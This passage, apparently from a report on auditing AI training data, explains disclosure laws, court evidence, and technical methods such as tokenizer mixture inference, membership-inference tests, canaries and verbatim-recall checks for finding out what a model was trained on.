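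The AI Office can verify that a provider filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a particular work, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains. A rightsholder would have to prove that in court. The threat of a fine is therefore better evidence that a provider has completed the template than that every answer in it is true.

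### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to generative AI systems that developers offer to people in the state, including older ones released since the start of 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. It has to cover, among other things:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
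- the number of data points, which may be a general range, and what kinds they are;
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law also requires a description of how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, which addresses quality slightly more directly than the EU template does. But the term "high-level" lets developers largely choose how much detail to give. A sentence like OpenAI's description of o3 would arguably satisfy several of these items while leaving most of the four questions in the first table unanswered.

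xAI sued California in December 2025 to block the law. It argued that its choice of datasets and its methods of processing them are trade secrets, that forcing it to publish them would amount to taking its property without compensation, and that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. It also called the requirements too vague to follow. If the trade-secret argument succeeded, it would protect the details that matter most to an outside evaluator.

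### Trade secrets, legal risk and missing reasons

Trade secrecy is a stronger reason for withholding some facts than others. Developers find good data mixtures and filters through expensive experiments, and a competitor could copy them cheaply. The name of a crawler has no such value. Even when the details are valuable, a developer could let an independent organisation inspect the data in confidence, and the Index awards a point for that.

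Developers also have legal reasons for disclosing little. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about data, and the Law Society of Ireland warns that the EU's summaries may expose providers to claims. The Index team replies that companies under similar pressures disclose very different amounts, since IBM scored on every data indicator and OpenAI on only one. That is a fair point, but IBM probably had much less to lose by disclosing its methods than a company at the frontier, since it put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at about $10 million.

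Even a complete list of contents would leave out the developer's reasons. The K2 team, for example, chose its mixture by extrapolating from small trials, but a list of shares would look the same if the team had guessed them or copied them from another developer. Someone judging the team's curation would want to know which happened, since a team that tests its choices is more likely to get the next mixture right.

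In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating what developers choose.

Requiring developers to give reasons would have its own problems. Stanford CRFM accepts "removes low quality data" as an adequate purpose for a processing step, and probably any developer could write that. Developers can also invent reasons afterwards. Outsiders can sometimes check a claim about contents with the tests that later chapters require, but they can seldom check a claim about motives without records made at the time.

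### Court records

Lawsuits sometimes make such records public. In US civil cases, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. Some of this material appears in rulings and unsealed filings, and an evaluator can compare it with what the developer had disclosed.

Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama model listed Books3, a collection that contained pirated books, among the training data. A group of authors sued that year in *Kadrey v. Meta* and cited the paper in their complaint, which lends some support to developers' fears about disclosure. Meta was less specific about later models, announcing in 2024 that the data for Llama 3 was "all collected from publicly available sources".

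Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling of June 2025 describes how Meta downloaded books from shadow libraries, which are websites that distribute pirated copies, and used them to train its Llama models. Meta's announcement was therefore accurate only if "publicly available" includes pirated books that anyone can download. OpenAI used almost the same phrase about o3. The Meta case is not evidence about what OpenAI collected, but it is a good reason not to assume that the phrase excludes pirated material. (Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour on fair use, largely because the authors had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The ruling is still useful for testing the disclosure, whoever won.)

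In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also a suit by authors, Judge William Alsup wrote in a ruling the same month that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. The company later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Such scans may be what Anthropic means by "physical texts" in its 2026 summary for Claude Opus 5, although the case concerned earlier models. Alsup held that training on the authors' books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion.

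The ruling also distinguishes the library from the sets of books that Anthropic selected for training, and notes that the company kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them. So finding a legal handbook in the library would make it more likely that some Claude model had trained on it, but would not prove it. To confirm that a particular model had, an evaluator would need the list of books selected for that model.

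Sworn testimony and internal messages are usually more reliable than a system card, because witnesses can face penalties for lying and the people who wrote the messages did not expect outsiders to read them. But the parties only seek evidence about what they dispute. These two cases were about books, so they contain little that would help someone judge the annotators, the graders or the share of Bengali web pages. Much of the evidence in such cases stays sealed, and the rest tends to become public only after the developer has replaced the models involved.

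## Estimating the make-up of the pre-training data

Developers rarely disclose how much of their training data is in each language, but many publish their tokenizers so that customers, who pay by the token, can work out costs in advance. A tokenizer's vocabulary depends on the text sample used to build it, so an evaluator can use the vocabulary to estimate the mix of languages in that sample. Estimating the mix in the model's training data is harder, because the tokenizer may be years older than the model and the developer may have built it from a different mix.

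### Estimating shares from the order of merges

Byte-pair encoding always merges the most frequent pair next, so the list of merges shows which pair was most common at each step. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break. That pair is common in code and rare in prose, so such an early merge suggests that the tokenizer's training data contained a lot of code.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this reasoning into a linear programme, a standard method for finding the best values that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The evaluator picks some categories, such as code and a list of languages, and collects example text for each. They then replay the tokenizer's merges on the examples, counting the pairs before every merge. Let α_i be the unknown share of category *i*, and let c_i,p(t) be how often pair *p* occurs in that category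 just before merge *t*. If the tokenizer merged pair *m* at that step, then for every other pair *p*:

Σ α_i c_i,m(t) ≥ Σ α_i c_i,p(t)

The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose that the sample contains only code and English, and that code has share *a*. These are the (invented) frequencies of three pairs, per thousand pairs of text:

| Pair | In code | In English |
|---|---|---|
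| p | 9 | 2 |
| q | 3 | 6 |
| r | 7 | 1 |

If the tokenizer merged *p* first, then *p* was at least as common as *q* in the whole sample:

9a + 2(1 − a) ≥ 3a + 6(1 − a)

2 + 7a ≥ 6 − 3a

a ≥ 0.4

So code makes up at least 40% of the sample. If the tokenizer merged *q* next, ahead of *r*, and the first merge left their counts unchanged, then 6 − 3a ≥ 1 + 6a, and code makes up at most about 56%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, each of which joined the most common pair available at that step, so the possible range becomes very narrow.

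The evaluator's examples never exactly match the text the developer used, so usually no set of shares satisfies every inequality. The programme therefore allows for violations and finds the shares that minimise the total violation.

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With ten languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with about 12 for random guesses. The method was less accurate at separating web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code, with a typical error of about 1.3 points, because different kinds of English share most of their vocabulary. These conditions were favourable because the example text came from the same source as the tokenizer's sample. When the researchers used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the error rose to about 1.7 points. That is accurate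 enough to tell 10% from 20%, but not to determine whether Bengali made up less than 0.1%.

They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. The figures are percentages of the tokenizer's sample, and the rest is other English text.

| Tokenizer | Code | Languages other than English | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 15.4 |
| GPT-3.5 (also GPT-4) | 62.6 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 39.0 | 7.4 |
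| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5 | 3.7 | 17.4 |
| Llama (also Llama 2) | 19.2 | 31.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama 3 (added tokens only) | 30.2 | 48.5 | 8.5 |
| Mistral NeMo | 18.3 | 46.6 | 9.6 |
| Gemma | 25.9 | 28.4 | 12.8 |

Some of these results match what the developers had disclosed. For example, OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's data to keep only English, and had announced that GPT-4o was more multilingual than earlier models.

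Meta reported that about 82% of the first Llama model's training data came from web crawls and 4.5% from books, but the estimates for its tokenizer's training data are 11.3% and 23.1%. The method is weakest at separating kinds of English, but a gap this large is probably not just error. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix, with more books. An evaluator who used the tokenizer to estimate the make-up of the model's data would have overestimated the share of books about fivefold.

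Developers can have good reasons to train the tokenizer on a different mix from the model. The large share of Arabic in the *K2-Horizon* tokenizer's sample, for example, is evidence of the team's priorities rather than an estimate of how much Arabic was in the model's training data. The pre-training mix may also change during the run, which leaves no single mix for the tokenizer's sample to match. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another language model, describes a run that began with 19 datasets and expanded to 57, and whose dataset shares were adjusted throughout.

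The method also depends on developers continuing to publish their tokenizers. Anthropic published one for Claude 2 but not for Claude 3. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out that developers can withhold the merge list, since a tokenizer can run without it. Withholding the list alone would do little to hide the make-up of the training data, because tokens are usually numbered in the order they were created, and Hayase and colleagues show that the merges can be reconstructed from that order. A developer would also have to renumber the tokens.

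If the tokenizer is secret, an evaluator can still send the same passage in several languages and compare how many tokens the developer charges for. A high count for Bengali suggests that the tokenizer's sample contained little Bengali. This test is much cruder, because in the researchers' experiments, languages that a tokenizer handled equally efficiently could differ tenfold in their true shares.

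### Testing for a whole dataset

An evaluator may want to know whether a particular source, such as a court archive, was in the tokenizer's training sample. Membership tests are easier to validate on tokenizers than on language models. Outsiders can't afford to train a frontier model with and without the archive, but anyone can train a tokenizer, often in a couple of minutes.

Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, used this to run the first such tests. They took about 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites and treated each website as a dataset. They trained a target tokenizer on a random half of the sites, then tried to identify those sites. The random split avoids the problem of comparing old articles with new ones. A classifier that looked only at the words on each site barely beat chance at guessing which sites were in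 the target's half.

Their most accurate test uses 96 "shadow" tokenizers, some trained with the site's data and some without. The evaluator looks for tokens that appear only when the site is included and checks how many of them are in the target's vocabulary. A version that needs less compute trains one shadow tokenizer and looks for rare tokens that occur mainly on that site.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why rare tokens are so informative about whether a particular site was included. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to enter the vocabulary. If the other sites contain it 950 times and the site under test contains it 100 times, it becomes a token only if that site is included. A string that occurs five million times elsewhere becomes a token either way. Their test measures how much of a site's text consists of rare tokens and compares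 this with the amount expected if the site had been left out. The order of merges, though very useful for estimating broad shares, gives almost no help in detecting a single site. Tong and colleagues' test based on it did no better than guessing.

The table shows the proportion of included sites that each test caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Test | Shadow tokenizers | Vocabulary of 80,000 | Vocabulary of 200,000 |
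|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of distinctive tokens (Tong and colleagues) | 96 | 26.8% | 34.6% |
| Frequency of rare tokens (Tong and colleagues) | 1 | 21.3% | 27.9% |
| Share of text in rare tokens (Jain and colleagues) | 10 to 20 | 23.5% | 36.8% |

A positive result from the overlap test would therefore be strong evidence. With the larger vocabulary, its likelihood ratio is about 35, which would raise an evaluator's confidence that a site was included from 30% to about 94%. A negative result would lower that 30% only to about 22%, because the test misses most sites that were included. Large sites are easier to detect, and the test caught 62.5% of those with 800 to 1,200 pages.

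These error rates may not hold for a commercial tokenizer. Nobody outside the developer knows which sites such a tokenizer was built from, so Tong and colleagues could not check their tests on one. The evaluator also has to imitate the developer's data and training procedure. When the researchers used shadow data from a different collection than the target's, the overlap test detected 21% of the included datasets. If a commercial sample is much larger than the one in these experiments, a single site would have less influence on which strings become tokens, so the tests would probably miss more of the included datasets.

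Some developers reuse another company's tokenizer. Llama 3's vocabulary, for example, starts with the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer, so a positive result based on those tokens would be evidence about OpenAI's data, not Meta's.

### Tokens that the model barely learned

An evaluator can sometimes see directly that the tokenizer's sample differed from the model's training data. A string that was common in the sample but almost absent from the training data has a token that rarely appeared in training. Researchers call these under-trained tokens, and also "glitch tokens" because they can make a model produce nonsense.

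An evaluator with weight access can look for under-trained tokens, which appeared rarely or never in the training data, by examining the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every training step. Regular updates counteract the shrinking for tokens that appear in the data, but the embeddings of absent tokens drift towards zero. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used embedding size and a similar measure to rank tokens by how likely they were to be under-trained, then tested the top 2% with prompts that make a normal token very easy to predict. It counted a token as under-trained if the model still gave it a probability below 1%. On OLMo, a model with public training data, the embedding measures closely tracked how often each token had appeared.

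"Fishing for Magikarp" found under-trained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never appear in its training data, in every model it tested. It usually found more in models whose tokenizer came from elsewhere. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed cases. OLMo, which used essentially the same tokenizer with different training data, had 178. The models differ in other ways too, but the size of the gap is consistent with a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's causing more under-trained tokens.

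A token can be under-trained even if the developer didn't change its data. Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens out of shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has a token for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", and the shorter one goes unused wherever the longer one fits. A token may also have come from very little text. Land and Bartolo traced several tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to single documents, including one that repeated a long run of placeholder Latin.

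An evaluator with only query access can ask a model to repeat a suspicious string and see whether it fails. The best-known examples of such strings come from GPT-4o. Soon after the model's release in 2024, MIT Technology Review reported that many of the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary were phrases from gambling and pornography sites, and that experts blamed poor data cleaning. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

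In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), experts labelled every token of three or more Chinese characters in this vocabulary. The share from pornography or gambling is more than 40% in one version of the paper and more than 23% in the conference version. Neither figure measures how much of the Chinese text was spam, because most Chinese words are short, so long tokens tend to be phrases that sites repeat word for word, as spam does.

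The researchers asked GPT-4o to repeat tokens, and it correctly repeated 96% of the normal Chinese ones and 54% of the spam-like ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which has an older vocabulary without the spam tokens, repeated all of the same strings correctly, so the strings themselves were not the problem.

One explanation is that OpenAI built the tokenizer from uncleaned text and removed the spam before training the model, which would mean its final filter worked well. Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that the filter let the spam into the pre-training data, though not into the later stages of training. They note that a model given one spam token tends to produce related ones, which it could hardly have learned to do without seeing them together. *What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data*, an analysis of OpenAI's open-weight models, also concludes that GPT-5 trained on phrases from adult websites.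 The analysis relies partly on the size of embeddings, and a reader objected that this depends on many other things.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate the amount of spam. Tokens with higher numbers tend to be rarer, so they used public datasets to fit a curve relating a token's number to its frequency. They then applied it to the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, which has its own token, and estimated that pages mentioning her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese data. As a check, they added such pages to a public dataset at that rate and trained a new tokenizer. Her name became token 181,497, close to its actual number of 185,946. But many different mixtures could produce a similar number, and the check does not show what OpenAI removed after building the tokenizer. On a public dataset where 2.1% of the Chinese text was polluted, the method gave an estimate of 3.1%.

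OpenAI kept using the same vocabulary long after GPT-4o. It states that the tokenizer for its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, extends GPT-4o's, and Zhang and colleagues found the same Chinese tokens in GPT-5's vocabulary. These tokens are evidence of how OpenAI cleaned a sample in 2024 or earlier, but they don't show that its cleaning was still poor when it trained GPT-5.

### Estimating knowledge cutoffs topic by topic

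Tests of what the model knows avoid this problem, because they give evidence about the model's own training. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data ends. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from the effective cutoff, the date that best matches the model's knowledge of a given source or topic. A model might know about elections up to March 2026 but describe Bengali tenancy law as it stood in 2022.

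One method estimates a source's effective cutoff using texts that exist in many dated versions, such as Wikipedia articles. The evaluator measures the model's log-perplexity on each month's version and averages over many articles. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff for that source. Comparing versions of the same article keeps the subject and style nearly constant, so a difference in perplexity is more likely to come from the date. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which few closed models now offer.

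With query access, an evaluator can instead ask about dated events. For Bengali law, they might write 40 questions for each quarter about new rulings and amendments, keep the difficulty as even as possible, and turn off web search. Suppose the model answers 80% correctly for every quarter up to the end of 2023, then 55%, 25% and 10% for the next three, and guessing would score 10%. Its effective cutoff for this topic is around the start of 2024, even if the stated date is two years later. With 40 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the estimate could easily be off by a quarter.

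Cheng and colleagues traced early effective cutoffs to two causes in public training datasets. New releases of Common Crawl contain a lot of old text. Deduplication also often fails to recognise slightly different versions of an article as duplicates, so several outdated versions can stay in the data and outweigh the newest one. A third likely cause is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the data contains relatively little about the last few months before any cutoff.

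An early effective cutoff is therefore a reason to suspect that data on a topic is stale or scarce, but it does not prove that the developer stopped collecting it. Post-training can also distort the measured cutoff. A model trained to decline questions it is unsure about may appear to know less about recent events than it does, and demonstrations written after the crawl can teach it a few newer facts.

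### Testing data quality with small models

None of these methods measures the quality of the data, which developers judge by experiment. They filter the same raw text in several ways, train a small model on each version with the same size, settings and number of tokens, and compare the results on a set of benchmarks. *DataComp-LM* turned this into a public competition in which only the data could vary. Penedo and colleagues (2024) used the same approach to build *FineWeb*, a large public dataset drawn from Common Crawl. They chose to remove duplicates within each crawl separately after finding, surprisingly, that removing them across all the crawls together produced worse models, apparently because what survived from the older crawls was disproportionately junk.

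Outsiders can copy much of this. Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would finish in about 83 hours. A university group could afford dozens of such runs, and it would need several for each filter, since two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

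The method is most useful when a developer has described its filter in enough detail for an evaluator to rebuild it. If a developer says it kept only pages that a named public classifier rates as educational, an evaluator can run that classifier on Common Crawl and count how many Bengali pages survive. That count requires no training. The evaluator can then train small models on the filtered and unfiltered pages and test both on Bengali. The result would show what the filter does to public text, though the developer may have made up for the lost pages with licensed books.

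Outsiders can sometimes get much of a model's training data. About 70% of the training data for *Motif 3* comes from collections NVIDIA has published, so anyone can sample and train on them. For most closed models, outsiders don't have the licensed archives or the filtered pages, and they don't know the proportions in which the developer combined them. They can test a method the developer describes, but not the dataset it produced.

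Small models can also give the wrong answer, because the best mixture or filter can change with model size and computing power, as earlier examples showed. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* found that small changes to the training settings can also reverse which dataset looks better, because each dataset has its own best settings. The paper recommends training the small models with a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step), which made their rankings of datasets agree much better with those of larger, carefully tuned models. An evaluator who wants to criticise a developer's filter should therefore repeat the comparison at two or three model sizes and learning rates, and check that the ranking stays the same.

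## Testing whether a particular text or another model's output was trained on

Evaluators have several tests for whether a particular text was in the training data, which an estimate of the overall mix does not show. Related tests check whether a developer trained on another model's outputs. The tests differ in the access they require.

| Test | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test | Was this passage in the data? | Probability |
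| Dataset inference | Was this collection of texts in the data? | Usually probability |
| Canary (a random string planted in a text) | Was the marked text in the data? | Probability |
| Verbatim recall | Can the model reproduce the passage? | Query |
| Self-identification and style | Did the model learn from another model's outputs? | Query |
| Descent test | Did training start from another model's weights? | Weight, or query for a less certain answer |

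*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that classifiers built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon could respond differently to records they had trained on than to other records.

### How a membership test scores a text

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes the simplest test, a loss threshold. An evaluator computes the model's log-perplexity on a passage from the legal handbook and flags the passage if the result falls below a cut-off. The test also flags predictable text, such as standard contract wording, that the model never trained on.

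The evaluator can correct for this by scoring the same passage with a reference model, ideally one trained on similar data without the passage, and subtracting that score from the tested model's score. Suppose the handbook passage has a log-perplexity of 2.1 under the tested model and 2.6 under the reference model, while a contract clause scores 0.9 under both. A loss threshold would flag the clause before the passage. The differences are −0.5 for the passage and 0 for the clause, so the calibrated test flags the passage first. A version that takes less compute divides the loss by the size of the passage after compression with zlib, since predictable text also compresses well.

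Min-K% averages the negative log probabilities of the least probable K% (say, 20%) of tokens in a passage. An unfamiliar passage usually contains a few names or figures to which a model assigns low probability. A model that trained on the passage should assign them higher probabilities.

The most thorough tests use shadow models. The evaluator trains many models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so that about half of them have seen any given passage. LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack) fits a normal curve to each group's losses on the passage and compares the heights of the two curves at the loss of the model under test. Suppose the losses average 2.0 for models that trained on the passage and 2.2 for the others, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model under test has a loss of 2.05, the first curve is about 2.7 times as high as the second at that point, so the likelihood ratio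 is about 2.7.

Few closed models still return probabilities, so evaluators can run these tests mainly on open-weight models. Researchers often report accuracy as an AUC, the chance that the test scores a random text from the training data as more likely to have been trained on than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### Why early scores were too high

Membership tests at first seemed to work well on language models. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events since the start of 2023. The best published test correctly identified 43.2% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%.

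Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, classified the same pages as members or non-members without querying any language model. A rule based only on dates identified 52.3% of members at the same false positive rate, and a classifier based only on which words each page contained identified 94.7%. The published test may therefore have detected little more than the age of the pages. Blind methods like these beat the best reported results on all eight benchmarks in the paper.

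Some researchers tried to avoid the problem by choosing members and non-members close together in time. One benchmark compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, on either side of a model's cutoff. Even on this benchmark, checking for a list of telltale words identified 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.5% for the best membership test.

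Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the error more directly in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They replaced WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia text, so that neither the older text nor the newer pages were in the tested models' training data. Min-K% still separated the two, with an AUC of about 0.7.

Evaluators can check their control texts with a blind classifier, which doesn't query the model. If the classifier can tell the suspected texts from the controls, a positive membership result is very weak evidence that the model was trained on the suspected texts.

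### How accurate the tests are on well-matched texts

For a fairer comparison, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, took members and non-members from the training and test portions of the Pile, a public dataset. They ran five tests on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for nearly every kind of text except code. On Wikipedia articles, the reference-model test scored 0.579 on the largest model (12 billion parameters). When the researchers replaced the non-members with newer articles, the score rose to 0.796.

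Two features of pre-training help explain the low scores. Models typically train on most documents about once, among billions or trillions of tokens, so any one document has little effect. Non-members also usually share some text with the training data. In the Pile's held-out biomedical papers, an average of 41% of the seven-word sequences also appeared there. However, someone asking about the handbook would presumably count a copy with one misprint as the handbook, while changing even one token of a training passage to a random one could make the tests classify it as unseen.

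Duan and colleagues used tests that needed fairly little compute, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues investigated whether stronger ones would do better in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models. On models trained once through an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Training one model on its data ten times raised the AUC to 0.797. The verdict on an individual text was often unstable and could flip when the researchers changed only the order of the training data.

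Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 287 were not, so confident verdicts were often wrong too. Half of all the candidates were members, which means that being in this group has a likelihood ratio of 713 / 287, or about 2.5. If the handbook were in this group, an evaluator's confidence that it was in the data would rise from 30% to only about 52%.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, object that Hayes and colleagues did not faithfully implement the rival test RMIA, but they too find that RMIA performs about as well as LiRA when there are many reference models. Their improved test reached an AUC of 0.945 on GPT-2 models after four passes of fine-tuning on a small set of news articles. Membership tests may therefore be more useful for small datasets that a developer repeats late in training than for web pages a model saw once.

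The best results of 2026 are only slightly better. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compared texts Pythia had been trained on by a certain point with texts scheduled for later in its training, and found that existing tests had limited success. *OLMo-Detect* ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, comparing training texts with texts not used in training that were matched in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. The simple zlib test was among those that tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. On pre-training data alone, zlib averaged 0.59. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. Deliberately mismatching the two groups shifted AUCs by as much as 0.42.

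Even 0.68 may be too high because of how *OLMo-Detect* chose its non-members. It excluded any that shared 20% or more of their 13-token sequences with the training data, to make sure that the rest were new to the model. Duan and colleagues had found that a similar filter raised scores by itself, because the texts that pass it are unusually unlike the training data. On biomedical papers, removing non-members that shared many seven-word sequences with the training data raised the AUC of Min-K% from 0.512 to 0.792.

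### Pooling weak evidence

A test that is almost useless on a single passage can still give convincing evidence when applied to a thousand. Suppose that members' scores point more strongly to training than non-members' by an average of 0.2 standard deviations, an AUC of about 0.56. An evaluator compares *n* handbook passages with *n* control passages. If the passages are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two average scores is √(2/n) standard deviations.

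| Passages in each group | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | 4.5 | 0.0004% |

Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues adapted to language models, uses this principle. The evaluator needs the suspected texts and a private set of the same kind, such as unpublished drafts by the same author, and splits both sets in two. The evaluator computes 52 membership scores for each passage in the first halves, then fits a linear model that weights the scores to separate suspected texts from private ones. This shows which scores work for this kind of text. The evaluator then applies the same weights to the second halves and tests whether the average weighted score differs between the suspected and private texts.

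On Pythia, this method distinguished training data from held-out data in all 20 parts of the Pile, at a significance threshold of 10%. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. Maini and colleagues found no false positives when they compared held-out texts with other held-out texts, but with only 20 comparisons, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 14%. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024), Puerto, Gubri and colleagues likewise concluded that membership inference works on language models, but only with multiple documents.

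Pooling magnifies bias as much as evidence. If the published handbook is more polished than its drafts, the model may predict it better even without having trained on it. A stylistic difference of 0.2 standard deviations would produce exactly the figures in the table.

Two variants don't need probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspected dataset and measures how much its outputs change on the rest. The outputs change more if the model had already trained on the dataset. An evaluator can use this method on a closed model only if the developer offers fine-tuning. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also uses only the model's outputs, but it is unreliable when the developer trained on fewer than half of the texts.

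### Canaries and other random strings

All of these tests need a false positive rate, which depends on how the model would have behaved without the text. Outsiders cannot retrain a frontier model to find out. Zhang and colleagues argue that control texts are not an adequate substitute, even if they match the suspected text perfectly before publication.

In one thought experiment, J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes every Harry Potter book from its training data. The model will still assign the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it was trained on reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. An evaluator who used the Osborne version as a control would wrongly conclude that the model had been trained on the books. The same problem would arise on a smaller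 scale with a widely cited legal handbook.

Canaries, such as the random number that a news site could add to each article, avoid it because nobody discusses a random string. If the publisher chose from *N* possible strings, at most *k* of them can rank in the top *k*, and a string the model never trained on is no more likely than the others to be there. So:

false positive rate ≤ k / N

An evaluator can test for a planted string, or canary, without knowing how the developer trained the model. But a crawler may strip out a canary hidden in a page's code, and a model may learn nothing from one that appears only once in its training data, so a negative result is weak evidence that the model was not trained on the text. Canaries must also be planted in advance, which rules out testing almost everything already published.

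*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses random strings already present in many pages, such as shortened web addresses, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and the hashes that programmers use to identify files. An evaluator can generate any number of new strings in the same format and compare the model's response to the real strings with its response to the generated ones. In tests on Pythia and OLMo, the researchers identified training datasets without false positives. Such strings are common in code and on technical forums, and tens of thousands remained even in a heavily filtered public dataset. The method would be less useful for a court archive, unless its pages included shortened web addresses. A real string may also appear on several sites, and a positive result would then not show which of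 them the developer used.

### Verbatim recall

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, that is normally the strongest evidence an outsider can get that the passage was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues approximate the false positive rate as the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a model that had never seen a 50-token passage would have ten equally plausible choices at each token, there would be 10^50 plausible continuations. Even after a million prompts, the chance of a coincidental match would be about 1 in 10^44.

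A model's ability to reproduce a passage is evidence that it was trained on that passage only if the text is unpredictable and the prompt doesn't supply the answer. Any model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4", for example. A summary is not enough. Authors who sued OpenAI offered ChatGPT's summaries of their books as evidence, but the model could have learned the plots from Wikipedia.

Recall of a passage also does not show which source the model learned it from. Many websites reproduce statutes and judgments, so an evaluator interested in the handbook should test recall of the handbook's commentary rather than the laws it quotes, and should check whether the model reproduces misprints found only in that edition.

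In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used the weights of open models to calculate how likely each model was to continue a book passage word for word. They found that the largest models had not memorised most of the tested books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter book and George Orwell's *1984*.

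Commercial models can also reproduce books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% from Grok 3. They recovered almost 96% of a book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. They used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

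A model's failure to recall a text is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on that text. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, where Meta had trained on the plaintiffs' books, Judge Chhabria noted that nobody had got a Llama model to produce more than about 50 words of any of them. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly identified as training data, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A commercial product may also block text that the underlying model could recite, as GPT-4.1's refusal suggests. An evaluator who can't extract the court archive therefore needs a positive control before concluding anything.

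### Training on another model's outputs

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Some developers disclose it, as the K2 team did, and the EU template requires disclosure. Outsiders who suspect undisclosed distillation usually start by examining the model's behaviour.

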